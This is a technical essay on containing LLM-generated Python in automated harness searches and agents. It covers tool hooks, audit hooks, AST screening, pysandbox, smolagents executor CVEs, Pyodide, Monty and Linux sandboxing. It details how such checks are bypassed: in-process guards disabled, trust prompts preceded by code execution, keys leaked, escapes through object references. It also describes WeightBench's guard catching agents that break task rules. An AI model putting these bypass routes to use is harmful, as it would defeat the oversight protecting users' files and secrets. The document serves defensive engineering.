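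The check still covers only what has to go through the host. If the candidate's process can open the user's files directly, it can do so without sending the host a request, and the check never runs. The operating system therefore has to block access that bypasses the host. The host then acts as a broker, a trusted program that carries out a short list of requests for the isolated code.

Claude Code can also send a hook's input to a web server, which makes the decision and returns it. This protects the code that makes the decision, but the agent's process still has to send the input. If the process acts without sending it, the server can't prevent the action, however secure the server is.

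A search loop also contains two agents, and a hook on the proposer can run before a candidate loads. In Meta-Harness, the proposer test-imports each new file through a tool call, so a Claude Code hook could block the import. However, the hook receives only the command, so it would have to inspect the file to judge whether the import is safe. The main program later imports the candidate without a tool call, so the proposer's hook doesn't run then.

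### A shell command before the first model call

A hook on model requests can also miss things that happen long after load time. The best harness that Meta-Harness found for TerminalBench-2 is a harmless example. Lee and colleagues report that it solved 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built agent it started from.

The main change is about 80 lines long. Before the first model call on each task, the harness runs one compound shell command in the task environment that collects the working directory, a list of files, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. The harness adds this to the first prompt, so the model can skip the two to four turns it would typically use to explore. The proposer made this change after six attempts in a row had lowered the score. It reasoned that adding information would be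 safer than changing the agent's control flow again.

The harness runs this command when it starts a task, not when Python imports the file. The model hasn't requested anything at that point, so a hook that examines only the tools a model requests would miss the command, and a log based on such hooks would leave out the agent's first action.

Banning commands like this would remove the improvement that the search found. A better place for the check is where the host sends commands to the task environment, because there it would apply whether the model or the harness wrote the command. But if the check refused this command, the researchers might not notice. The new code has a 15-second time limit and fails silently, so the agent would carry on without the information, perhaps with a lower score.

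### Python's audit hooks

Unlike hooks on tool calls, Python's audit hooks work at load time. Python 3.8 introduced them in 2019, following the proposal PEP 578. A program registers a function with `sys.addaudithook`, and Python calls it for events such as importing a module, opening a file, connecting to a server or starting another program. The function receives the event's name and some details, such as the file's path. If it raises an exception, Python abandons the operation.

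When a host registers an audit hook and then imports `weather_tool` for the first time, Python reports the import, the opening of the file and the execution of the compiled code to the hook before the module prints "top of the file". If `default_city` connected to a server, Python would report that too, with the address. These reports don't require a model call or tool request. A program can't unregister an audit hook in the normal way once it has added one.

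So an audit hook can be in place early enough, and it covers many load-time actions that a tool hook misses. But an ordinary assignment that replaces the scorer's grading function triggers no event, and a compiled library can open files through its own C code without triggering one. The events also carry less meaning than a tool call. An event can show that the process is opening a file for writing, but not why.

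Protecting the audit hook is the bigger problem, because it runs in the same process as the candidate. The Python documentation says audit hooks are mainly for collecting information and are unsuitable for building a sandbox, and warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks registered from Python. For security-sensitive uses, it says a program should at least register its hooks through Python's C interface before the interpreter starts up, and remove or closely monitor modules that can modify memory.

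An audit hook is still useful if the candidate is carelessly written but not hostile. A log of the files each candidate opened during import can explain why one crashed or why a directory disappeared. The log is weak evidence about a hostile candidate, because the candidate could have interfered with the hook that wrote it.

### A guard paired with a sandbox

A check inside the process can still be useful if something else contains the code. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) combines the two. It tests whether language models can understand and repair a neural network by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. To prevent agents from adjusting the network by trial and error instead, each task limits how many times they may run it, sometimes to zero.

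The operating system can't enforce this limit, because running a network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and so does much of the analysis the rules allow. A cap on computation wouldn't work either, because some permitted analyses take more computation than running the network once. The check has to depend on what a calculation is for, which is the same reason people put hooks on tools.

WeightBench therefore wraps the weights in a modified NumPy array. The wrapper measures the compute used by each matrix multiplication and tracks where the numbers came from. If a result passes through the sequence of operations characteristic of a neural network, the guard records a violation. The final score comes from this record, not from the agent's own report of what it did.

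The guard loads through a `.pth` file, the mechanism that the LiteLLM attackers used, so it normally starts before any of the agent's scripts. The agent can't edit the file because the directory is read-only. Marasini and colleagues write that the guard "meters what [the process] computes", while a separate operating-system sandbox limits the files and network connections that the agent can use.

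They tested the combination with 29 scripted attempts to cheat and 30 honest scripts, running each three times. The audit flagged 28 of the cheats every time and missed the other, which the sandbox blocked. None of the honest scripts triggered a false alarm. These results are encouraging, but the team wrote the cheats for its own system, and scripted cheats don't adapt when blocked.

The results with real models are harder to interpret. The audit quarantined 39 of 312 runs (one in eight) and gave them a score of zero. Nobody had reviewed these runs by hand when the group published the results, so some may be false alarms. Here, a false alarm from the in-process guard produces a wrong score that a person can later correct, but a mistake could do much more harm if the guard were the only thing protecting the user's files.

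### Project settings that ran code too early

Hooks also run code, so they can create the problem they are supposed to prevent. Claude Code reads hooks from several places, including `.claude/settings.json` in the project directory. A team can share this file through its repository, which gives everyone who downloads the project the same hooks. A hook can run when a session starts, before the user has typed anything, so Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a new project.

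In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws they found in this arrangement, all of which Anthropic fixed before publication. In July 2025 the two researchers reported that a hook in a project's settings could open the calculator as soon as the user answered "Yes, proceed" to the trust prompt, even though the prompt suggested that Claude Code would ask again before it ran anything. GitLab's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), confirms that the prompt didn't properly explain this. Anthropic rewrote the prompt in August.

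CVE-2025-59536 was worse, because a project's code could run before the user accepted the trust prompt. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports this flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 but doesn't mention hooks. Donenfeld and Vanunu trace it to MCP servers, programs that give an agent additional tools. A project's settings could approve the project's own servers in advance, and Claude Code then started them immediately. In their test, the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered trust prompt.

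The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could expose the user's access key without the project running any code. A project setting could direct Claude Code's model requests to a different server, and Claude Code sent the first requests, which included the key, before the user had answered the prompt. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by delaying all such requests until the user agrees.

Hooks could also run too early. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) describes a later flaw, published in April 2026, that let a specially crafted repository skip the trust prompt and run its hooks immediately. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* also lists hooks among the project settings that could run code before the prompt appeared. In Donenfeld and Vanunu's test, by contrast, the hook ran only after the user clicked. These accounts may concern different versions or flaws.

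Except for the misleading warning, these failures happened because steps ran in the wrong order. The trust prompt was a sensible check, but the program had already acted on the project's files before the user could answer. A harness has the same flaw if it imports a candidate before checking whether it can be trusted.

According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex requires a user who has accepted a project to also review the exact definition of each command hook before it runs. The review doesn't cover the contents of files mentioned in the definition, so a user might approve a hook that runs `check.py` without seeing what `check.py` does. A local MCP server in the project's configuration gets no such review and can start before the user's first prompt.

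An automated search has nobody to answer these questions. Claude Code has a non-interactive mode for such uses. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks from a project's skills, which are packaged sets of instructions, can run in this mode even if nobody has marked the folder as trusted, and the same trust rule applies to hooks in settings files. Claude Code normally picks up changes to the settings files while it is running. A candidate that can write to the proposer's project directory could therefore add a hook that runs in the proposer's session, with access to the proposer's environment variables.

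An administrator can prevent this with the `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting, which blocks project and user hooks but keeps the organization's managed hooks. Whoever starts Claude Code can also turn off project hooks for a single run with a command-line option that overrides the project's settings. Neither measure restricts the candidate's own Python, and the first works only if the candidate can't write to the managed settings.

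## Screening the source and restricting the language

The host can inspect a candidate's source text and refuse to load it, or run the candidate in a version of Python that lacks the dangerous functions. Both methods work at the level of Python code and don't rely on the operating system.

A source check is useful in a harness search because it takes a fraction of a second, needs no special permissions and works the same way on a Windows laptop and a Linux server. It runs before the candidate is loaded, so the candidate can't act first. It can also produce a more useful error message than the kernel does. For example, it can report that line 14 calls `open` and that candidates must get their data from the host, which the proposer can fix in its next attempt.

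### AST-Guard

Mukherjee and Tanjim use a check of this kind, AST-Guard, in MoMHa, which searches for harnesses that are accurate, refuse unsafe requests and use few tokens. They also call their system Meta-Harness, but it is separate from Lee and colleagues' system of the same name. They use an accuracy-only version of Lee and colleagues' system as a baseline.

The name refers to the abstract syntax tree that Python builds when it parses a file. AST-Guard checks each candidate's tree against four kinds of rule:

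- Imports. A candidate may not import modules that give access to files, the network, other processes or the interpreter's own machinery. The list includes `os`, `subprocess`, `socket`, `requests`, `pathlib`, `ctypes`, `sys` and `importlib`.
- Calls. It may not call `open`, `exec`, `eval`, `compile` or `input`, among others. The ban also covers `getattr` and `setattr`, which read and change a part of an object whose name the program supplies as a string.
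- Attributes. An attribute is a name that follows a dot, as in `files.rmtree`. The guard bans `rmtree`, `system`, `popen`, `listdir`, `communicate`, `urlopen` and a few more, whatever object they belong to.
- Structure. The file must define a class named `Harness` with the methods `__init__` and `run`.

AST-Guard's rules vary with the task. The list of permitted imports is shorter for coding and SQL tasks than for text classification. For mathematics, AST-Guard allows `eval` and `compile` so that a harness can evaluate an expression such as `3*(4+5)`. This is a large exception, because `eval` runs a string as Python and AST-Guard doesn't check strings for code. A harness that passes the model's reply to `eval` would run code that didn't exist when AST-Guard did its check.

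A candidate that passes the source check moves to the mock run, where the validator imports the file and tries the harness on three dummy examples with canned model replies. Mukherjee and Tanjim write that this catches about 90% of malformed candidates in under a second. Unlike Langflow's validator, this one executes code only after checking the source. The remaining candidates run on 50 examples with a real model, and the loop drops any that score clearly below the current best. About 30% of proposals pass all four stages.

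The system also has what its designers call a sandbox, which limits each call to 30 seconds and each evaluation to 300 seconds, 100,000 tokens and 200 model calls. The candidate starts in `/tmp` with no environment variables except `PATH`, so it doesn't inherit keys. The host gives it a ready-made model client instead, but if the client runs in the candidate's process, the key is probably in that process too.

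None of the listed limits blocks file access or network connections. The working directory only sets where relative paths start, so a program can still open other files by their full path. Mukherjee and Tanjim write that AST-Guard and the sandbox prevent file and network operations during the search, but by their own description only AST-Guard restricts them.

### What a structural score of 1.00 measures

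Mukherjee and Tanjim also report a structural safety score based on six equally weighted checks: the candidate parses, has no banned imports, no banned calls, and no banned attributes, defines the `Harness` class, and has no shell commands in its strings. On seven tasks with synthetic data, MoMHa's candidates average 1.00, compared with 0.62 for the baseline, which searches without this screening.

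MoMHa necessarily scores 1.00 because AST-Guard rejects candidates that break the rules. The score measures conformity to those rules, not whether any candidate tried to read, or could have read, a file it shouldn't.

The baseline's score also makes it look more dangerous than it was. None of its candidates parsed on two of the tasks, finding names in text and writing SQL, so it scored 0.00 on both. Full marks on those tasks would have raised its average to 0.90, so they account for about three quarters of the gap. A file that doesn't parse is the safest kind of candidate, since Python won't execute any of it. Part of the remaining gap comes from missing `Harness` classes, which break the interface but pose no threat.

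The results are also inconsistent. The baseline achieves 68.6% accuracy on the name-finding task, which is higher than MoMHa's 56.2% and impossible for a program that doesn't parse. Perhaps the 68.6% comes from a fallback harness.

### The weather module under these rules

AST-Guard would reject the earlier `weather_tool.py` because it has no `Harness` class. With that class added, the file would pass, and its four load-time lines would print during the mock run as before. The table shows how the verdict changes if `default_city` does something else, assuming the file contains any import the line needs.

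| Line in `default_city` | AST-Guard | Effect if the file loads |
|---|---|---|
| `return "Oslo"` | Accepts | Harmless |
| `return open("city.txt").read()` | Rejects | Reads a setting from a file |
| `return os.environ["CITY"]` | Rejects | Reads a setting from the environment |
| `return getattr(settings, "city", "Oslo")` | Rejects | Uses "Oslo" if the settings contain no city |
| `while True: pass` | Accepts | The import never finishes unless a time limit stops it |

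The rejected lines all do something ordinary here, but the bans on `open` and `os` are still reasonable, because they could also read a private file or an access key, and a harness can get its settings from the host instead. The endless loop isn't a serious problem as long as the time limit also covers the import.

A stricter guard could allow only imports, constants and plain definitions at the top level, with no decorators and no function calls in default arguments. Loading the file would then run very little of the candidate's own code, although the libraries it imports would still execute. The host could use this time to prepare its checks. But the scorer calls `run` a moment later, and the candidate then has the same access it would have had during the import.

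### Why a source check makes mistakes

No source check can identify every harmful program and accept every harmless one. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a Python program deletes a file. It would have to work on a program that runs a long calculation and then deletes a file. That program deletes the file only if the calculation ends, so the checker would also have to determine whether any given calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

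A checker can still avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. It can reject every program it can't fully analyze, which loses useful programs, or accept every program that shows no known sign of danger, which lets some harmful ones through. This trade-off is worse in Python than in many languages because a Python program can compute the name of the attribute it accesses, replace a function while running, or redefine what a dot or a plus sign does for its own objects. A checker often can't determine from the text alone which function a line will call.

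AST-Guard compares names, so it can reject harmless code and accept code it should block. It bans `communicate` because Python uses that name for exchanging data with another process, so it would also reject a harness in which two simulated speakers have a method called `communicate`. A permitted library, meanwhile, may contain file functions whose names are not on the list. The guard also doesn't read the source of imported libraries, so it would not have detected the altered LiteLLM package if the candidate had permission to import it.

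An experiment by Mukherjee and Tanjim shows how much wrong rejections can hurt results. They repeated the search on three tasks with other models as the proposer. On mathematics and coding, GPT-5.4 wrote candidates that called `getattr`. AST-Guard rejected them, the system fell back on its baseline harness, and the combined score for accuracy, safety and token use was 0.000 on both tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 0.103 on mathematics and 0.606 on coding. On the third task, which tests refusals of illegal requests, GPT-5.4 scored 0.709 and Sonnet scored 0.530, so GPT-5.4 could write a good harness.

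GPT-5.4's calls to `getattr` may have been as harmless as the one in the table. The proposer's instructions list the banned functions, but evidently this wasn't enough. Mukherjee and Tanjim describe rejection as "silent", meaning the loop logs the candidate and continues. A message with the line number and a permitted alternative might have saved these two searches. It would also have made better use of the main advantage source checks have over the kernel.

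### Removing functions from a full interpreter

A check of the text can't determine everything the code will do, so the host can also restrict it while it runs, by giving the candidate a Python environment without `open` and other dangerous functions. Python's standard library had an early module for this, `rexec`, which ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions. Changes to Python's classes opened security holes that Python's developers couldn't readily fix, so they disabled the module in Python 2.3 and left it out of Python 3.

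Victor Stinner, one of those developers, made a more determined attempt with pysandbox. It ran untrusted code inside CPython, the standard interpreter, written in C, and hid whatever was dangerous. He already acknowledged in *Add a frozendict builtin type* (Stinner, 2012) that the design relied mostly on a list of forbidden things, so that "any omission would lead to a vulnerability".

Stinner's later account, *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), covers three years of such omissions. In 2010 a programmer known as Tav challenged Python's developers to break his small sandbox, and they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea was worth saving, added more protections and released pysandbox 1.0 in June. People tested it through a chat bot that ran whatever Python they typed. They found the first escape three months later, another just after he had fixed the first, and more seven months after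 that. In 2013, participants in a security challenge targeting pysandbox found two vulnerabilities in less than a day.

One of the two could read files through Python's error messages, even though Stinner had blocked the usual ways to open a file. This convinced him that the design was wrong. He could block `open`, but he couldn't find every unrelated feature that accessed the file system.

The protections also prevented code in the sandbox from deleting dictionary entries and the host from passing it arbitrary objects. Stinner wrote that pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. In a follow-up message, he said he had hoped to make it part of CPython but had given up. The project's repository, vstinner's *pysandbox*, includes a warning to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

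### How ordinary objects lead back to the host

Pysandbox failed mainly because Python objects refer to one another. A function refers to the variables of the module that defined it. An object refers to its class, a class refers to related classes, and an error report refers to the functions that were running when it occurred. Debuggers, test tools and many libraries depend on these links.

When a sandbox removes the name `open` from the candidate's environment, the function stays in memory because the host and the standard library still need it. Other objects refer to it directly or through a few intermediate steps. An attacker needs only one path to the function, so the sandbox's designer has to block every path from every object that the candidate can get.

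Bugs in the interpreter are also a danger. Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C in the main directories of Python 3.4, and a mistake in any of them might break the sandbox. Giving the untrusted code only a few simple types helps less than one might expect. Stinner points out, in a message quoted in *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016), that the type for text strings alone is about 20,000 lines of C.

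When Stinner gave up on pysandbox, some participants looked for a compromise. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, quotes Glenn Linderman's suggestion of "a restricted subset, compiled by a validating compiler". RestrictedPython, a library that grew out of the web application server Zope, works this way. It rejects some kinds of statement and rewrites others. For example, it turns reading an attribute into a call to a guard function that the host supplies. The host can then refuse access to a particular object, which a list of banned names can't do.

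According to its documentation, RestrictedPython helps a developer define a trusted environment for running untrusted code, but it isn't a sandbox or a secured environment. The developer has to choose which functions and objects to include. That suits a website where editors write short scripts using a small, stable set of functions. Even so, in 2025 the maintainers had to fix a possible escape caused by a bug in CPython itself.

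### The local executor in smolagents

Developers of AI agents have a practical reason to run Python inside the host's process. Smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, lets a model write its actions as Python code instead of separate tool requests, so the model can store one tool's result in a variable and pass it to the next tool. This code is different from a candidate harness, but in both cases the host has to run Python that a language model has just written.

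By default, smolagents runs the code with its own `LocalPythonExecutor`. According to Hugging Face, the executor loads the code's syntax tree and executes it one operation at a time, instead of passing the whole program to the standard interpreter. It permits only approved imports and limits how much the code may do. Hugging Face later added a check on each value an operation returns, to catch dangerous functions and modules however the code obtained them.

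This is much stricter than a check of the source, because the executor works with actual values, not only names. But the executor is a Python program, and the values it handles are ordinary CPython objects with all their references to other objects, so its designers have to anticipate the same paths that Stinner did.

The vulnerability databases record several omissions:

- July 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape in version 1.14.0 that used approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in 1.17.0.
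- September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reports another escape, caused by incomplete checks on some of Python's special attributes. An attacker first had to trick the model into writing the harmful code. Version 1.21.0 contains the fix.
- March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* states that the September fix was incomplete, that an exploit is public and that Hugging Face did not respond to early contact about the flaw. The affected version is a development version of 1.25.0.
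- July 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026) covers a different problem in version 1.24.0. Code in the executor could use the `requests` library to make the host contact other servers, possibly including internal ones that an outsider can't reach. A user has to approve this library first.

The security company Snyk's database page *smolagents@1.26.0* also lists this later version as vulnerable to code injection through the local executor. The vulnerability may be the March flaw or a related one.

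Hugging Face's description of its local executor has become more cautious. An early version of *Secure code execution* described the executor as "designed for security" and reported no damage in many uses, but conceded that it was "not watertight". For example, if a user approves the image library Pillow, a model could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures. This requires no escape, because the library is designed to save pictures. *Python code executors* now states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote executor for untrusted code.

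The image example shows why the list of approved imports matters. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security company NCC Group, advises against extending it. The paper recommends using the model's Python for logic, arithmetic, text and calls to tools, and leaving databases and the internet to specially written tools with their own limits. That could work for short scripts, but a candidate harness often needs a library for model calls or text search, and each added library lets the candidate do more.

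The record shows that the executor is a poor barrier against an attacker, but it is weaker evidence about accidents. An in-process restriction can still stop a model from calling a file-deleting function by accident, and Hugging Face's early experience suggests that it often works well enough for this. It would be a mistake to store an access key next to the executor on the assumption that nothing can get out.

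### Separate state, shared access

Since version 3.14, Python's standard library has included a module for running several interpreters in one process. Each of these subinterpreters has its own imported modules and variables, so a candidate that replaces the grading function in its own copy of a module would not normally affect a scorer in another subinterpreter. Subinterpreters therefore remove much of the contamination that makes repeated reloading unreliable, but they are not sandboxes.

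But the subinterpreters all share one process, including its user account, environment variables and open files. If the candidate deletes a directory, it's gone for all of them. The Python documentation warns that low-level operations in one interpreter can accidentally or maliciously affect another's open files.

The sandbox in Temporal's Python library is similar in this respect. Temporal runs workflows that may last for weeks, and it recovers from a crash by running the workflow's code again from its recorded history. This works only if the code makes the same decisions each time, so the sandbox loads a fresh copy of most modules for each run and blocks many calls that could give different results, such as reading the clock. Temporal's documentation states that the sandbox catches mistakes and isn't secure. A candidate may need a clean state for a fair score, but neither feature removes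 access the process already has.

### Starting with no access

The approaches so far start with a powerful interpreter and remove features. A better design for untrusted code starts with an interpreter that can't reach anything outside itself and adds functions one at a time. If the designer forgets to add a function, the code stops with an error that the proposer can read, whereas forgetting to block one in pysandbox may let the code escape.

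PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, had a sandbox of this kind while Stinner was still working on pysandbox. Coghlan (2014) explains in *Reviving restricted mode?* that by default all system access had to go through a host application in a separate process. The untrusted program could use the full language, because any attempt to open a file became a request that the host could refuse. In *Sandboxing Python* (Stinner, 2012), a PyPy supporter argues that this leaves far less code to review. Stinner agreed that the design looked better, but said that CPython users needed security too.

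He later also objected, in a passage Coghlan quotes, that someone still has to write the policy that determines which requests to allow, and that this is hard. That is a fair point, but writing the policy seems easier for a harness search than for programs in general. A candidate that classifies legal cases needs past cases, the new description and a language model, and has no obvious need for the rest of the computer.

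With an interpreter that offers two such functions, the main part of a candidate could look like this:

```python
cases = find_cases(description, 5)
prompt = "Similar cases:\n" + "\n".join(cases)
prompt = prompt + "\nName the charge: " + description
answer = ask_model(prompt)
```

The host supplies `description` and runs `find_cases` and `ask_model`. `find_cases` returns only training cases, so the file can't read the hidden answers, and `ask_model` uses a key that the interpreter never holds. All of these statements are at the top level and run as soon as the interpreter receives the file, but that is no longer a problem. If the file also called `open`, it would fail immediately, whether or not any model call had taken place.

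### WebAssembly and Pyodide

WebAssembly makes it possible to do this with CPython itself. It is a format for compiled programs that web browsers and some other software can run. The software running the program, called the host, gives it a block of memory and a list of functions. The program's instructions can do calculations, read and write that memory, and call the program's own functions or those on the list. No instruction makes a system call, so the program can open a real file only if the host has supplied a function for doing so.

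Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. A candidate in Pyodide can import `os`, call `open` and follow any reference from one Python object to another, but the file system it sees normally exists only in memory. Even if it corrupts the interpreter, it is still confined to the same block of memory and can call only the same host functions. The bugs that worried Stinner therefore matter much less here, because security depends mainly on the WebAssembly engine and the host's functions rather than on all of CPython.

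The host's functions are the weak point in Pyodide's usual setup. Pyodide was designed to let Python and JavaScript work together in a web page, so by default Python code can use JavaScript objects from the host program. In a browser, the browser's own sandbox limits what those objects can do. On a server, the host program may have access to files and the network, so running CPython in WebAssembly does not guarantee isolation. The developer also has to restrict Python's access to JavaScript objects or confine the host program.

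Pyodide also limits which packages code can use. It can install most pure-Python packages, but those with compiled parts need a special build, which exists for many popular libraries, including NumPy and pandas, though not for all. Code in Pyodide can't start another program, and ordinary network libraries may need changes. A text-classification harness could probably adapt to these limits. The TerminalBench-2 harnesses would need the host to run their shell commands.

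### Monty

Monty, by the company Pydantic, is a new and much smaller interpreter for code that language models write. Unlike the smolagents executor, it doesn't use CPython's objects. According to Pydantic, it doesn't depend on CPython at all, so it lacks the connections that defeated pysandbox. Code in Monty can affect the outside world only through functions the host provides.

The interpreter also limits memory and time. In Pydantic's example, `'x' * 10**12` would create a string of a trillion characters, but Monty raises an error before trying to allocate the memory. When the code calls a host function, Monty can save its entire state as bytes and resume later. A host could therefore pause a candidate while a person decides whether to approve an expensive request, without keeping a process running.

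The tradeoff is that Monty supports a much smaller language than Python. When Pydantic's founder, Samuel Colvin, was interviewed on the podcast Talk Python, Monty didn't support classes, `with` statements or `match` statements. Colvin said he was "amazed by how much LLMs just don't need classes". Pydantic has said that support for classes and `match` is coming soon, but it doesn't intend to support third-party packages. Monty also offers only a small part of the standard library.

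The candidates in the harness searches MoMHa, Meta-Harness and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* are all classes, so a version of Monty without classes couldn't run any of them unchanged. Researchers could redesign the interface around plain functions, as in the example with `find_cases`, and run heavier work such as text search on the host. But this would shrink the search, because the proposer could no longer discover an improvement that depends on a library nobody had thought to offer.

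Monty's security record is still short. Pydantic's public challenge, Hack Monty, led to the discovery of a vulnerability. Pydantic has since explained how the flaw arose, given reasons to believe that no others of the same class remain, and announced a second challenge. It also cites its choice of Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and its decision to support only a single thread. Some parts of Monty use Rust's `unsafe` mode, which switches off part of this protection, and Pydantic reviews them with particular care.

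Monty is a young interpreter, and one vulnerability isn't a reason to dismiss it. Pysandbox's design kept producing new holes, whereas a flaw in Monty is more likely to be an ordinary bug that its developers can find and fix. But if Monty runs as a library inside the host process, a serious bug could give the candidate access to everything that process can reach.

A second barrier would reduce the damage if code escaped from Monty. In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison compiles Monty to WebAssembly and runs it in a browser, so escaped code would still be inside the browser's sandbox. For customers who want stronger security, Pydantic sells a version that runs the same interpreter in a container isolated by the operating system.

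## A separate process under operating-system rules

The main argument for placing the boundary at the process is that the kernel can block any attempt to open a file or contact a server, whether it comes from a top-level statement, a compiled library or a shell command that the candidate starts. The kernel's checks don't depend on Python, so recovering `open` through ordinary objects, which was enough to defeat pysandbox, doesn't help the candidate if the kernel blocks access to the file. The host can also set the rules before Python starts, so they apply both while the module loads and afterwards.

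Linux and macOS already include the mechanisms for restricting a process, so there is no disk image to build or virtual machine to start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool of this kind that adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start-up. But a new process normally starts with all the access of the account that started it, and someone has to remove that access.

### What a plain child process provides

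The simplest version has no rules at all:

```python
subprocess.run(
    [sys.executable, "-c", "import weather_tool"],
    timeout=60,
)
```

This starts a second Python interpreter with its own memory. The candidate can no longer replace the scorer's grading function by assignment, because that function is in another process. If the candidate crashes or calls `sys.exit()`, the host gets an exit code and continues. If it loops forever, the host kills it after a minute. This prevents most lost runs when the code is merely buggy.

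When the time limit expires, Python kills only the process it started, so any other program the candidate launched can keep running. The host can put the child in its own process group and kill the group, but a process can leave its group.

The child still has the ambient authority of the user's account, including network access, and it inherits the host's environment variables unless the host passes a different set. Inherited open files and connections are easier to overlook. A process refers to each of these by a number called a file descriptor, and it can use an inherited one without a new permission check. Python's `subprocess` closes all but the three standard descriptors by default, but other ways of starting a process may leave them open. Access to other processes under the same account is also easy to overlook. The candidate can terminate the host, and on Linux it can usually read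 the environment variables the host started with from a file under `/proc`, the directory where the kernel publishes information about processes. Giving the child an empty environment is therefore not enough to hide a key that is in the host's environment.

### A forked process has the host's memory

Unix systems traditionally start a program in two steps. The first, `fork`, copies the calling process, including its memory and open files. The second, `exec`, replaces the copy's memory with a new program. Python's `os.fork()` performs only the first step, while `subprocess` has the effect of both, so its child process starts as a clean interpreter.

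If the host loads the hidden test answers into a variable and then forks a child to import a candidate, the child gets its own copy of the answers. It can't change the host's copy, but it can read its own, for example through the main module in `sys.modules`. Deleting the variable before the import isn't a reliable fix, because other objects may still refer to the answers, and Python doesn't necessarily overwrite memory it has released. The child may also inherit a database connection on which the host has already logged in.

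Python's `multiprocessing` module can start workers by forking the host or by launching a new interpreter. On Linux, it forked the host by default through version 3.13. Since 3.14, it forks workers from a separate server process by default, so a scorer's isolation can depend on its Python version. Explicitly choosing the `spawn` method gives each worker a new interpreter, but the worker still inherits the host's environment variables.

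Forking is useful when a large library takes several seconds to load. Wang and Zheng include an operation that runs the initialization once and then forks many confined workers. This is sensible if the parent process has loaded only what every candidate may read.

### Worktrees and virtual environments separate versions

A Git worktree is an additional working directory for a repository, with its own checked-out branch. Developers often give each coding agent a worktree so that the agents don't overwrite one another's edits. Worktrees provide no other protection, because a program started in one can open files in any other.

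Worktrees also share the repository's `.git` directory, which holds the history, the branches and any scripts that Git runs automatically. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets a command in a worktree write to the main repository's `.git` so that `git commit` works, but blocks writes to the `hooks` directory and the `config` file inside it. If a search stores each candidate on its own branch, code in one worktree could therefore still damage another candidate's branch.

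Separate virtual environments keep two candidates' library versions apart, but both interpreters run under the same account, so either candidate can edit the packages in the other's environment.

### User accounts and resource limits

The oldest way to reduce a process's access is to run it under another account. An administrator creates an account for candidates, and the host starts each child under it. The kernel then prevents the child from opening the researcher's private files, terminating the host or reading the host's variables. The child can still use the network and open files that every account may read. Two candidates under the same account can also interfere with each other. Setting this up usually requires administrator rights, which a researcher on a shared cluster may not have.

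OpenAI says Windows has no ready-made equivalent of the sandboxing tools on macOS and Linux. The stronger of Codex's two Windows sandbox modes therefore combines dedicated low-privilege user accounts with file permissions and firewall rules.

Resource limits cap what a process can use, such as processor time, address space, file size or the number of open files. They prevent an endless loop from occupying the processor indefinitely or a growing log file from filling the disk, but they don't protect secrets, since reading a key takes almost no time or memory. Many limits apply to each process separately, so a candidate limited to 30 seconds of processor time could start ten child processes with 30 seconds each. Linux control groups, or cgroups, can cap a group of processes together, but an ordinary user often needs an administrator to set them up.

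### no_new_privs, seccomp and Landlock

On Linux, a process can also restrict its own access without administrator rights. The trusted code that launches the candidate does this just before the candidate starts. The kernel passes these restrictions on to every process the candidate creates, and none of these processes can remove them.

The first step is to set a flag called `no_new_privs`. Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with more rights than the user who starts them. Once the flag is set, the process can't gain extra rights by starting such a program, but it keeps the rights it already has. The kernel requires the flag before an ordinary user can apply seccomp filters or Landlock rules.

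Seccomp filters system calls. The launcher supplies a small program that examines each call's number and raw argument values, then allows or refuses the call. This filter can stop a process from creating network sockets, for example, but it can't allow access to one directory and forbid access to another, because a file path reaches the kernel as the address of text in memory, and the filter can't read the text at that address.

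A filter that lists forbidden calls has the same weakness as pysandbox, because Linux often has several ways to do the same thing. For example, a process can submit file operations in batches through the `io_uring` interface, and a filter on the usual call for opening files never examines them. A list of permitted calls is safer, but it may break a library that starts using a new call after an update.

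Landlock restricts file access, which seccomp handles badly. The launcher lists directories and the operations allowed in each, and the kernel refuses the other operations that the rules cover. Landlock checks the file that a path leads to, so a symbolic link to a private file doesn't get around the rules. Newer versions also restrict TCP connections by port and some communication between processes. Wang and Zheng's tool refuses to run with a Landlock version older than the one in Linux 6.12.

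Landlock also has limits. A rule for port 443 allows every server on that port. Wang and Zheng had to handle UDP traffic by other means. Files already open when the rules take effect stay usable. As of Linux 6.12, Landlock doesn't cover every operation, so a process can look up the size of a file it may not read. Permission for a directory extends to everything beneath it, so a launcher can't simply make a project writable except for its `.git` directory.

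### Namespaces, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside, so a candidate can't reach any server. In a new process namespace, the candidate can't see or signal the host's processes. When the first process in that namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others in it, which closes the gap in the time limit.

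A mount namespace gives the candidate its own view of the file system. This view starts as a copy of the host's, so it hides nothing until someone builds a smaller one. Bubblewrap, a command-line tool for Linux, does this by starting with an empty file system and adding only the directories the user names, each read-only or writable. A read-only directory can sit inside a writable one, which solves Landlock's problem with `.git`.

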